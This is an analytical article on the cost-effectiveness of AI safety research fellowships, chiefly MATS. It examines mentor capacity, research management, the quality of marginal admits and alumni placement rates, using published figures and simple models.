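In a hypothetical field with 100 trainees, 100 openings and 80 placements, training one person costs $40,000 and funding one opening for a year costs $150,000. If a is 0.5, an extra placement costs $100,000 through training and $375,000 through new openings. Training is cheaper, even though its marginal cost per placement is twice its average of $50,000. If a is 0.1, an extra placement costs $500,000 through training and about $208,000 through new openings. The two options cost the same when a is about 0.21.

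A high marginal cost therefore does not by itself show that a funder should stop paying for training, since the alternatives may cost more. Training compares better over several years, because the funder pays for it once but may have to pay a salary every year.

Counting people can also mislead the funder if some produce much more than others. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* instead uses a year of research (2,000 hours) by a scientist of average ability as its unit, and adjusts for differences in productivity. Both models above could use this unit, but someone would have to judge how much each person's research is worth.

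### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published an estimate of *a* for AI safety, and most of the numbers needed to calculate one are missing. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates in 2026 does not separate out those who are qualified for the jobs they want. It also leaves out people from earlier years who are still looking for work and candidates who never did a fellowship, and *N* should include both groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no reasonably reliable estimate of how many people work full-time on AI safety in 2026. Nobody has counted how many newcomers the field's senior staff could supervise.

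Job advertisements give a rough idea of openings. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses three years of AI safety and security listings on the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Research skills were listed in 1,571 of them, or about 520 a year. At that rate, the 2026 estimate would mean four or five fellowship graduates for each research posting.

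That ratio is too crude to measure competition. Many jobs never appear on the board, one advertisement may lead to several hires, and some fellows go into policy or begin doctorates. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* warns that the organisation has become better at finding jobs to list, so growth in the listings may overstate growth in openings. But newcomers can't fill every post. In a small sample of 69 roles, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found only 11 that stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years.

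The time it takes to fill a vacancy may let us estimate the exponent a without a complete census. In the matching model, openings fill at a rate of P/V, which equals A·(N/V)^a. When conditions are stable, the average time an opening stays vacant is the inverse of that rate. If the number of trainees per opening doubled and nothing else changed, the average vacancy would be 29% shorter if a is 0.5 and only 7% shorter if a is 0.1. Several years of data on vacancies newcomers could fill and the number of people looking for work might distinguish between these two values.

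Will Hannay (2026), who runs a commercial job board, has begun to collect similar data from 94 companies. Among 500 roles that had opened and closed, the median role stayed open for 46 days, and the median for alignment and interpretability roles was 41. He records a role as closed when it disappears from the employer's site, which usually means that someone was hired but can also mean that the employer withdrew the post. The data also mix junior and senior roles and omit how many people are looking for each kind of work, so they are not yet enough to estimate a.

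## Do mentors and research managers limit how many people can be trained?

A MATS participant normally meets their mentor for at least an hour a week. The mentor helps choose the project, comments on results and answers questions between meetings. Arrangements vary, according to *Summer 2026*, MATS's web page for that round. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that studies neural networks mathematically, offers at least an hour a week and often two or three. One mentor who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, holds a one-hour group meeting and schedules other meetings as needed. A mentor in AI theory meets each participant one-on-one for an hour and also holds a two-hour group meeting.

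The format determines how much of a mentor's time an extra participant takes. With the theory mentor's timetable, one participant needs three hours a week and four need six, so each person after the first adds one hour. The interpretability mentor's scheduled time doesn't change, although each person gets less of the meeting in a larger group. The average of three hours a week that participants reported in Winter 2023-24 is therefore probably more time than an extra participant would have taken from their mentors.

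A research manager also meets most participants every week, mainly to keep projects moving. The manager asks what is holding the work up, whether the participant needs more computing power and what the mentor should know. Managers help with grant applications, deadlines and disagreements between participants, which leaves the mentor more time for technical questions.

### How coaching became research management

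At first, MATS offered participants optional coaching through a team called Scholar Support. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that 49 of the 60 participants in Summer 2023 used it, for a total of 160 hours, and that ten people accounted for half of that time. Coaches kept these meetings confidential from mentors. Participants had a reason to hide their problems from mentors, who helped decide who could stay on after the main program.

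Confidentiality also prevented a coach from warning a mentor that a project was in trouble. Two participants with the same mentor might see different coaches, and then nobody could notice that both had the same difficulty. In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, one of its mentors. A staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of his participants and sent him a report. Perez said the notes provided "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins.

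MATS made research management the default that winter. Of the 56 participants who answered its final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once.

### Mentor numbers have grown faster than participant numbers

MATS says on its Manifund page that it grew from 30 participants and five mentors to 60 participants and 15 mentors. The pages and reports for individual rounds give a slightly different starting point and show a much larger change since then.

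| MATS round | Participants | Mentors | Participants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The 2022 figures come from MATS's *Summer 2022* and lower the starting ratio from six participants per mentor to 4.4. For Winter 2023-24, MATS counts 20 mentors in its summary but lists 23 by name, and doesn't explain the difference. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives the 98 participants and 57 mentors.

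At the 2022 ratio in the table, adding 20 participants required four or five mentors. At the 2026 ratio, it would require about 17, but much of the increase probably comes from mentors sharing projects. In a large group that MATS calls its "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects to participants. Each project has a primary mentor, and co-mentors may join meetings when needed. If all 100 mentors worked in pairs, each pair would supervise an average of 2.4 people.

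Counting co-mentors as one mentor, MATS found that the median participant shared a mentor with one other person in Summer 2024 and with two others in Winter 2024-25. Some mentors take far more people than the average suggests. Neel Nanda, for example, has worked with about 60 MATS participants over the years.

The number of mentors is a poor measure of how many people MATS can train. A co-mentor who attends a few meetings adds much less capacity than someone who runs a project, but each counts as one mentor in the table. Total mentor hours in each round would be a better measure.

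### Mentors' time is scarce, but many people want to mentor

In 2023 MATS said mentor time was its limiting constraint, and Rocket and colleagues gave this as a reason the program turned away good applicants. Of the participants who had used Scholar Support, 55% said their mentor would probably or definitely not have given them more time if asked.

But funding limited the size of both 2023 rounds, and most mentors in the second had room for more people. Only 20% of Winter 2023-24 mentors said that another participant would have taken time away from their existing participants.

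Both descriptions can be right, because a good mentor's time may be too valuable to spend on a weak applicant even when the mentor has room for another strong one. MATS cited the scarcity of mentor time to justify a high bar for admission, which doesn't show that it had no more mentors to offer.

Since then, the case that mentor numbers are not the binding limit has grown stronger. Kidd reported 78 mentor applications for Winter 2024-25, and MATS later gave the number as 87. Those 87 applicants asked for 223 participants in total, while MATS expected to admit 80. For Summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor. MATS accepted every mentor applicant in Summer 2022, when it had only seven mentors, but accepted 27% in Winter 2026.

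Mentors who applied to MATS for Winter 2024-25 asked for an average of 2.6 participants each. At that rate, 80 places would require 31 mentors and 120 would require 47. More than enough mentors applied for the larger round, but MATS would have had to accept the next 16 on its list.

### Could the mentors MATS rejects supervise well?

For Winter 2024-25, MATS recruited 12 advisors from AI companies, research nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers to rate applicants, with a median of four advisors per applicant. MATS generally accepted people with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It set these cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so they would probably have been lower in a larger round.

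Someone who supervises well can still get a low rating. When MATS chose mentors for Winter 2023-24, it considered their mentoring experience, but also how much their research might reduce the risk from AI, how new their research direction was and what they would otherwise do. After that round, MATS decided that it was supporting too much interpretability research. It then accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied for Winter 2024-25, and may have turned down some good supervisors.

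There is a little evidence that MATS can take on many new mentors at once without disappointing participants. In Summer 2023, 10 of the 15 mentors had returned from the previous round, and participants gave their mentors an average rating of 8.0 out of 10. The following winter, 16 of the 23 mentors were new, and the average rating was 8.1.

This is weak evidence about the mentors MATS turned down, because MATS had chosen the 16 newcomers. Participants may also be happy with a mentor who gives poor research advice. MATS keeps individual ratings private, so outsiders can't tell whether most rejected mentors narrowly missed the cut-off or fell far below it. MATS could find out more by assigning one participant to each of several mentors just below the cut-off, then asking independent researchers to compare those participants' work with that of others.

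Less experienced mentors might also need more help from staff. MATS already limits how many participants work with less engaged mentors, unless the applicants seem able to direct themselves. If the next 16 mentors needed closer support, training their participants would cost more, even though the mentors cost nothing.

### What an hour of mentoring costs

After Winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors how large a grant they would have valued as much as research management, and how many productive hours research management had gained them. Among mentors who reported gaining any time, the answers implied an average value of $690 per hour gained.

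At that rate, the 30 hours that mentors spent on the average participant were worth $20,700, nearly as much as the $22,400 MATS paid for an extra seat. If 80% of participants find AI safety work, including mentors' time raises the cost per placement from $28,000 to about $54,000.

That estimate is probably too high. Research management gave mentors more than extra time, so dividing its full value by the hours gained overstates the value of an hour. MATS's totals also imply that only about 15 mentors answered the question about grants. If group meetings let a mentor spend only one hour a week on an extra participant, the cost of mentoring that person for ten weeks falls to $6,900.

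Of the mentors who answered, 74% took time for mentoring from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. Many fewer mentors than expected felt that the program had advanced their own research agenda. MATS attributes this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks. Rocket and colleagues also concluded that some Summer 2023 participants were unlikely to do research important enough to justify mentoring them.

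Some of the benefit of mentoring comes later. One mentor said the experience had given them the confidence to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two. Another thought that without their mentoring, two fewer people would have had a fellowship of this kind.

That second mentor's answer may not apply to everyone, because some mentors said they would have mentored for another program that winter. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running the Astra fellowship at the same time. If MATS recruits a mentor who would otherwise have worked with Astra, and Astra cannot find a replacement, MATS's growth does not increase the number of people the field trains.

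### Can research managers help a mentor take more people?

The median mentor in Winter 2023-24 gained four productive hours over ten weeks from research management, and all the mentors who answered gained about 130 hours in total. That is enough for four more participants if each takes 30 hours of a mentor's time, or 13 if each takes one hour a week. Research management might therefore have made room for 7% to 21% more participants in a round of 63.

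MATS didn't have the money to use that extra capacity at the time. It expected research management to increase the number of participants per mentor in better-funded rounds, when more mentors would reach the maximum they had set.

An hour with a research manager does not always save an hour of a mentor's time. Of the mentors surveyed, 57% said that they would probably not have given participants the extra time themselves. In those cases, research management gave participants more support without freeing up the mentor. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after learning from the research manager what participants wanted, which may well have taken more of the mentor's time.

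Research management may still be worthwhile even if it does not create any more places. Participants and mentors together valued it that winter at about $184,000, or $2,900 per participant. If a research manager costs $100,000 a year and looks after eight people, ten weeks of their time costs about $2,400 per participant. The salary is illustrative, and people may exaggerate the value of a service they did not pay for.

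Eight participants per research manager is a plausible number. The 2024 extension run by MATS had 36 participants and two research managers, who were based in London. About 16 of the participants worked there, so each manager had about eight people if they covered only London and 18 if they covered everyone.

The number of places in a round understates this workload because it leaves out extensions. A 12-week round with 120 people requires 1,440 participant-weeks of support. If 75% of them stay for another six months, they require 2,340 more. Mentors are usually less involved by then, and MATS found that research managers were more helpful during the extension than during the main program. A program that hires only enough managers for the main round could therefore have too few during the extension.

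Research managers are reportedly among the hardest senior research staff to find, even though a good one does not have to be an outstanding researcher. The evidence is mostly people's impressions of the job market. One possible reason for the shortage is that some mentors want managers with more research experience, and people with that experience can often get research jobs instead. Of the mentors who had a research manager in MATS's Winter 2023-24 round, 40% thought the manager could have more research experience. MATS then planned to hire three or four more managers for the next round and to make research experience a key factor in choosing them.

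There is no clear sign that a shortage of research managers has stopped MATS from growing. MATS offers most participants and mentors weekly meetings with research managers, according to *Winter 2026* and the pages for the summer rounds before and after it. The three pages use identical wording, so they are better evidence of what MATS intends to provide than of what each round received.

Money can also save mentors' time before a fellowship starts. In Winter 2023-24, MATS could afford coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to choose who would be tested. For mentors who needed engineers, MATS then bought enough tests to screen applicants before the mentors read their applications. The time saved grows with the number of applications.

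### Why some places stay empty

At least a few of the 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance work reportedly have unfilled places. The claim rests on research that was still unpublished in spring 2026, and it came without a count of the affected programs or their unfilled places. It is a reason to ask individual fellowships about unfilled places, but it is too vague to support an estimate for the whole field.

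A training program can have empty places despite hundreds of applications. In Summer 2023, 461 people applied to MATS, but one mentor accepted nobody because none of their applicants met the mentor's standards. Other mentors accepted up to 31% of theirs. If ten mentors have two places each and three of them find only one suitable person, the program fills 17 of its 20 places, even if the other seven mentors turn away dozens of good applicants who don't want to work on those three mentors' topics.

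Mentors can avoid some of this by sharing applicants. A single application to the MATS megastream reaches all of its mentors. The interpretability mentor who holds group meetings also interviews people who completed Nanda's trial research project but did not get a place with him.

Filling an empty place is usually cheaper than adding a new one, because the office, staff and mentor are already available. But if the mentors considered all the remaining applicants too weak, filling the empty places will produce cheap placements only if those applicants do better than the mentors expected.

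## Is the next person admitted weaker than the average participant?

Kidd's figures imply that another MATS placement costs $51,000 if the next participant is as likely to find work as earlier ones were. Even then, the field gets less for that money if the next participant's research is worth less than theirs. Commenters argued about this in 2024 under *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, for which a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to compare the value of things a funder could pay for.

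As a common unit of value, the blogger chose one more technical researcher graduating from a program like MATS, "at the center, not the margin", so respondents had to picture a typical graduate, not someone who only just got in. Respondents compared that graduate with giving $1 million to a capable grantmaker who shared their values. In the median answer, one researcher was worth $125,000, which the blogger rounded to $100,000. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses and discarded the rest, mostly for failing a comprehension check. Answers varied widely, and the blogger recommended using them only as a very rough starting point.

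A commenter called yams, writing from inside MATS, pointed out that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS round. That fits MATS's own figures from around then, $22,400 and $24,400 per extra seat. An unnamed critic replied that this didn't show MATS should get more money, because the survey had valued a typical graduate, while more funding would pay for the marginal one, who is worse. When yams doubted that the difference was large, the critic asked why MATS wouldn't drop its worst participants and admit the better ones instead.

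### One ranking or many?

The next person admitted is weaker than the average participant, as the critic claims, when a program ranks all its applicants correctly and admits them in that order. If it has already taken everyone who scored 8 or 9 out of 10, the next place goes to someone who scored 7.

yams replied that MATS has no such list. Mentors pick participants by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same top choices. Data from Summer 2026 partly support this. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis generated in May 2026, found that mentors in interpretability gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors working on how to oversee and control AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

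That analysis is unsigned and appears on its own website, separate from MATS's. It uses MATS's application records and mentor evaluations and includes recommended changes for the next round, so it may well be an internal document, but nothing in it confirms that MATS endorses the findings. The count of 189 applicants whom mentors ranked for Summer 2026 comes from the same collection.

The analysis also found some agreement between mentors. MATS gave applicants a composite score for research, technical and soft skills. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher composite 82% of the time. This is partly because applicants needed a high composite to reach the mentors at all. Among the roughly 600 who reached them, the figure is 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of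 that group. They seem to agree more about who is too weak than about who is best.

When each mentor ranks applicants separately, the next person admitted is still weaker than the average participant, because a mentor with two places who gets a third gives it to their third choice. But quality falls more slowly than it would if every mentor wanted the same people. In that case, the last of 60 mentors to choose would get the 60th-best applicant. When mentors want different people, most can have their first choice, and their third choices may be strong too.

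yams also argued that an extra place often lets MATS support a mentor it would otherwise have left out. The new participant may then be that mentor's first choice. But MATS selects its mentors too, so the decline may show up in the quality of the mentor instead. The critic's question applies here as well. If a new mentor's first choice is better than an existing mentor's third, MATS could have swapped them without growing. A funder paying for 20 more places is buying the difference between the best group of 100 that MATS could assemble and the best group of 120. The weakest people in the larger group may be working with mentors who have been there for years.

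A program's size might also change who applies. Another commenter on the survey suggested, without data, that the best people may come only if the program is large enough to include the collaborators they want. Someone replied, also without data, that the opposite would happen because strong applicants care more about the group's average quality than its size.

An additional participant can contribute less than earlier participants even if they are just as able. In a separate discussion, yams agreed that adding more people of the same kind has diminishing returns. In interpretability, yams expected five people running experiments, one manager and one person developing new ideas to achieve more than 30 people running experiments.

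### Why the average can rise as a program grows

According to yams, the Summer 2024 round was larger than any before it, and its participants were more skilled, judging by mentors' feedback. This shows that a program can grow from one year to the next without admitting weaker participants overall, but it doesn't show whether the next person admitted would be weaker than the average participant in the same round.

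Suppose a program takes four people one year, with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6, an average of 7.5. The next year more people apply, and it takes six, with scores of 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7. The average rises to 8.5. The last person admitted scores 7, which is higher than the previous year's 6 but still well below the new average. If the program had still taken only four people, the average would have been 9.

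MATS's applicant pool has grown much faster than its number of places. It accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By Summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. If applicants' ability had followed the same bell curve in both years and MATS had ranked them perfectly, the weakest person admitted in 2025 would have been better than the average person admitted in 2022.

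In Summer 2026, MATS offered places to 5.7% of applicants, up from 4.3% the previous summer, though the figures are not quite comparable because some people turn down offers. Pivotal usually accepts around 3% and says similar programs accept between 1% and 5%. SPAR expected to accept more than 8% in its latest round.

These acceptance rates are weak evidence of how good the people just below the cut-off are. The same person may apply to seven programs and lower the rate at each. Programs also affect their own rates by making it easier or harder to apply. Pivotal shortened its application for summer 2026 so that most people could complete the main form in under an hour. That may attract more applicants with little chance of admission, which would lower the acceptance rate without changing who gets in.

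People also disagree about what "weaker" means. MATS says its participants' technical ability has consistently risen. Some researchers think recent participants understand less about why advanced AI could be catastrophic and are therefore likely to contribute less. Both claims can be true, because many mentors now choose participants mainly for their skill at running experiments.

### How well can a program predict performance?

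If nobody can tell in advance which applicants will do well, the last person admitted should be about as good as the rest. yams said that MATS had repeatedly seen participants it thought it had already assessed do better or worse than it expected.

Even when the ranking is useful, the last person admitted often turns out to be better than the average participant. Suppose again that ability follows a bell curve and a program admits the 5% of applicants with the highest scores. If the scores measure ability perfectly, the average participant is 2.06 standard deviations above the average applicant, and the last person admitted is 1.64 above. (A standard deviation measures how widely applicants are spread. About one in six is more than one standard deviation above the average.) If the scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with ability, and so explain a quarter of the variation in it, both figures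 halve, to 1.03 and 0.82. The last person admitted is then still weaker on average, but has about a 40% chance of being better than the average participant.

The real correlation is unknown, but some evidence suggests it is modest. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that interviews, first impressions and work trials are all unreliable guides to a new researcher's ability. Its author applied for internships at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was rejected without an interview both times, and later worked at Redwood Research. The post also gives a senior researcher's earlier and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, and the senior researcher had at first considered one of the two strongest performers below average. These ratings are one person's judgement,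 and hindsight may have affected them.

The unsigned MATS analysis compares applications with the ratings mentors later gave the people they supervised. Information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three rounds. The summary wrongly gives about 25% as the maximum, but that figure is better read as a rough typical value. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but in three rounds they had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The analysis recommends giving the test little or no weight. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal.

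Coding ability may still matter, and this result doesn't show that MATS could admit applicants at random, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted. Applicants with poor coding scores usually needed another strength to get in, such as an excellent research record, and these other strengths can hide the value of coding among participants. Rejected applicants with poor coding scores may have had no such strength.

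Admitting only high scorers also makes any score look less useful than it is. In the 5% example, a score that explains 25% of the variation in ability among all applicants explains only about 4% among those admitted, because their scores are similar. Application information that explains a quarter of the variation in ratings among participants might therefore explain considerably more among all applicants. The next person admitted would then be weaker, relative to the average participant, than the weak correlations suggest.

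The analysis also found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four rounds from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026, and that 25% to 35% of participants counted as high quality in each round. This is mildly reassuring, since a sharp fall in quality should have been visible. But the average could stay in that range even if some participants were weaker. For example, if 80 participants average 7.4 and another 20 average 6.4, the average for all 100 is 7.2. Mentors may also adjust their standards to the people they see, and new mentors may rate more generously than those they replace. The ratings mostly reflect one overall impression of each person, so they are unlikely to reveal a decline in a particular skill. They also begin with the round that yams praised, so they can't show whether that round was better than earlier ones.

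MATS centralised part of its review of applications for Winter 2026, and ratings did not noticeably improve. For Summer 2026 it also had a language model advise on which applicants suited which mentors, but according to *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, mentors still made their own decisions. The analyst thinks the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. If so, a program that wants to grow without admitting weaker people may do better to attract or prepare more strong applicants than to refine its tests.

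### How much a weaker participant raises the cost

Whether a small difference in ability matters depends on how much it changes the value of someone's research. yams thought that the impact of researchers described in the same words could vary more than ten-thousandfold. The table continues the example of a program that admits 5% of its applicants. It shows the value of the last person admitted relative to the average participant, and what it then costs to get as much research as an average placement provides, starting from $51,000.

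| Effect of one standard deviation more ability | Perfect ranking | Ranking with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research is worth 3 times as much | 57% ($89,000) | 78% ($65,000) |
| Research is worth 10 times as much | 21% ($243,000) | 55% ($93,000) |

Poor prediction of applicants' performance narrows the gap between the last person admitted and the average participant, as yams argued, but does not close it. In the discussion, yams conceded that if applicants did fall into a single ranking, the last person admitted might be worth less than 80% of a typical participant. The value of MATS would then fall from "four to five times" its cost to three or four times, and it would still look like a bargain.

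The case for funding an extra participant has since become less clear. The survey values a typical participant at $100,000. At that value, an extra participant was worth funding at the 2024 price of $22,400 if they were worth more than 22% as much as a typical one. At the later price of $40,800, they have to be worth more than 41% as much. If only 80% of participants go on to AI safety work and the rest contribute nothing, the threshold rises to 51%. Three of the four cases in the table exceed that threshold, two of them narrowly, and the fourth falls far short. The $100,000 valuation is uncertain enough to change the result.

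MATS could replace some of this guesswork with its own records. Mentors rank the applicants they might take. For each mentor, MATS could compare the later work of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked applicants among those admitted. Someone who didn't know the rankings would have to judge the work, because mentors may rate their favourites more kindly. If the two groups did equally well, MATS would have good reason to think the next few people on its waiting list would do as well.

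## How many participants find AI safety work afterwards?

Published placement rates for AI safety fellowships range from just over 35% to about 80%. Much of the difference comes from what each program counts as a placement and how many alumni it reached. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest possible rates for the whole group, counting either none or all of the people missing from the data as placed.

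| Group | Date | People with known outcomes | What counts | Rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four MATS rounds | Early to mid 2024 | 72 of about 157 | Alignment work, including independent research | 78% | 36% to 90% |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | December 2024 | 18 of 36 | Full-time AI safety work | 61% | 31% to 81% |
| Nine fellowships in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | 2025 | A third to a half of alumni | Chris Clay's own judgement | About 80% | 27% to 93% |
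| MATS alumni from before 2025 | 2026 | No figure | Work "directly in AI safety/security" | 80% | Unknown |
| Past Anthropic fellows | 2026 | Probably all | Full-time safety work at Anthropic | Over 35% | Higher if other employers count |

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. It received answers from 72 people, or 46% of those alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of the 72, 49% said they were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or 56 people.

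The rate for the whole group was between 36%, if none of the other 85 alumni worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If half of the 85 worked on alignment, the overall rate was 63%, which is still well below the published figure. At Kidd's $40,800 per seat, the average cost per placement would be $113,000 at a rate of 36%, $65,000 at 63% and $45,000 at 90%.

The true rate was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. This is uncertain, though, because busy researchers at AI companies may also ignore surveys.

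The 49% also includes internships as well as permanent jobs, and it may include doctoral students. MATS's examples of what alumni were doing include a first-year graduate student at Oxford and someone working on an AI Safety Camp project, but MATS doesn't say how these people answered the survey. MATS also found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If those who gave no details did equally well, about 35% of all respondents had taken a job this way since MATS. Some of those jobs may have been outside AI safety, and other alumni may have found work without a formal application.

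Only one respondent reported working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni said the same but answered too late for MATS to include them in its statistics. When asked about AI companies, MATS said alumni on safety teams there had generally chosen the alignment category.

### Does independent research count as a placement?

Counting the independent researchers, each placement costs about $52,000 at Kidd's price. Without them it costs about $83,000.

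The survey category "conducting alignment research independently" could include both researchers living on grants and people living on savings. Grant recipients are doing paid AI safety work, which is a good reason to count them as placed, but someone living on savings would be working on AI safety without having a placement.

Independent research on a grant differs from a job in two ways that matter to a funder. The grant may last only a few months, and one alumnus who had tried working on short-term grants found it "too stressful" to continue. The money may also come from the funder that paid for the training. Participants in the spring 2024 extension had to find their own funding, and according to MATS it generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or from Open Philanthropy, which was already a major funder of MATS. If a funder pays for someone's training and then for a year of independent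 research, the placement lasts only as long as the funder keeps paying.

However, an independent researcher doesn't take a job that an employer would have given to somebody else. Displacement may therefore be lower than for an ordinary job, although researchers also compete for grants. A program could avoid much of this confusion by reporting separately how many alumni have an employer, how many have a grant and how many work without pay.

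### The spring 2024 extension

MATS followed up with the 36 people who continued their research in an extension from April to July 2024. Eighteen of them took part in a survey and interviews, with data up to early December, a little over four months after the extension ended. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) were doing none.

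MATS also sorted the same 18 people by occupation:

| Occupation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Established organisation | 3 | 17% |
| Co-founder of a new safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |
| No employment | 3 | 17% |

MATS gives the share at established organisations as about 17%, but its summary puts only 6% at technical safety organisations. The outcomes add up to 18 people only with the higher figure. The two figures may differ because only one of the three employers does technical safety research.

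The 33% doing independent research overlap with the 61% working full-time on AI safety, so the two shares can't be added. If all six independent researchers worked full-time, only five of the 11 people in full-time safety work (28% of the whole group) were doing another kind. The 17% without employment may not be the same people as the 17% who did no safety work. MATS defines employment as any paid position, including one in academia or in a program that provides an income, so a second paid fellowship counts as employment but unpaid safety research does not.

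These results are below the earlier survey's 78% only under the stricter definition. If part-time and occasional safety work counts, the rate is 83%. The follow-up also took place soon after the extension, when some people were still looking for permanent jobs.

MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied for the extension, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and their funding. Those accepted might therefore do better than other participants in their round, although some of the others may have skipped the extension because they already had a job.

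Few participants got the jobs they wanted most. Near the end of the extension, about 43% of the 16 people who answered a separate survey named an existing safety organisation as their first choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so. One person joined such a company, but in a technical role outside safety.

### How reliable is the 80% figure?

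Kidd's 80% figure for people who took part before 2025 also appears in MATS's notice for the Autumn 2026 round and in a MATS mailing-list notice for the summer round. In an Effective Altruism Forum post advertising the same summer round, MATS omits the cut-off and says that about 80% of all alumni work in the field. The claim limited to pre-2025 participants is probably the accurate one, since Kidd and both notices use it.

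The cut-off is reasonable, because recent participants may still be in an extension. But it excludes the 98 Summer 2025 participants and everyone in later rounds. A funder considering whether to expand rounds from 100 to 120 people is using a placement rate from a period when most rounds were much smaller.

The rise from 78% to 80% also isn't evidence that placements have improved. The 2024 survey counted alignment and control research, while the newer claim covers the broader category of AI safety and security. That might include an alumnus working on AI policy in government, who had no option that clearly fit in the 2024 survey. MATS may also have changed its method. When it published the survey, it said it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% comes from that research, it may have far fewer gaps than the survey, but MATS doesn't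 explain in the notices how it got the figure.

Clay also found that about 80% of alumni in his dataset were working in AI safety, which seems to confirm the figure. He used AI tools to extract information from profiles, then decided himself whether each person's work counted as AI safety, without a formal definition. He produced the result quickly and describes it as directional.

His result is weaker confirmation of MATS's figure than it looks, because about a third of the profiles in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (218 of 647) are of MATS alumni. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship, and counting them as working in AI safety would raise the rate.

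Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. If he found a third, the share of all alumni working in AI safety could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the others do, to 93%, if all of them do. A commenter pointed out that MATS reported 446 alumni, about twice as many as Clay found, and suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to mention MATS. The commenter also thought some senior researchers might have removed it from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages, which would bias the result the other way.

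The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data reports a later survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. Its table covers 106 of them and implies that 101 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a leading AI company, so at least 81 would have to be in both categories. That is possible if a company's safety team counts as a safety organisation, but it would mean that more than three quarters of the 106 worked at leading AI companies. The analysis's summary gives a different share for safety organisations, between 50% and somewhat over 80% of respondents.

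MATS also asked some participants about their careers too soon. Thirty-three of the 106 were still in the Summer 2025 round or its extension, or had only just left. Some may have named MATS as their employer. The analyst warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. These rates are too unreliable to use in a cost calculation.

### Outcomes at Anthropic and ERA

Anthropic's figure of over 35% covers only the fellows it hired itself. MATS's 80% covers jobs at any employer, among alumni who have had at least a year to find one, so the two rates can't be compared. Anthropic's figure is probably better evidence that people got jobs, because Anthropic knows whom it employs, while MATS relied on a survey.

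ERA gives examples of alumni careers instead of a placement rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* says the program has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 who work on reducing risks from advanced AI, at employers such as the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and RAND. Those 27 are at most 13.5% of its fellows, but ERA presents the list as a selection, so the real share is probably much higher. The list may also be out of date, since it places one alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), while her profile on the same page says she now works at Microsoft. In an earlier post about alumni careers, ERA said it did not intend the post as proof of impact and might publish a separate evaluation.

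### People who do more than one fellowship

The 72 people in Clay's dataset who went on to another fellowship were 11.1% of the total, but the share varies a good deal between programs:

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
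| Talos Network (AI governance) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

ERA's alumni were about three times as likely as MATS's to do another fellowship afterwards, so ERA's cost per placement depends more on whether another fellowship counts as a placement. Suppose ERA spent $40,000 on each of the 84 people in the table and counted 67 of them as placed (the $40,000 and the 67 are invented). Each placement would then cost about $50,000. In Clay's data, 17 of the 84 went on to another fellowship. If the 67 included all 17, and none of them had yet found a job, excluding them would leave 50 placements at about $67,000 each.

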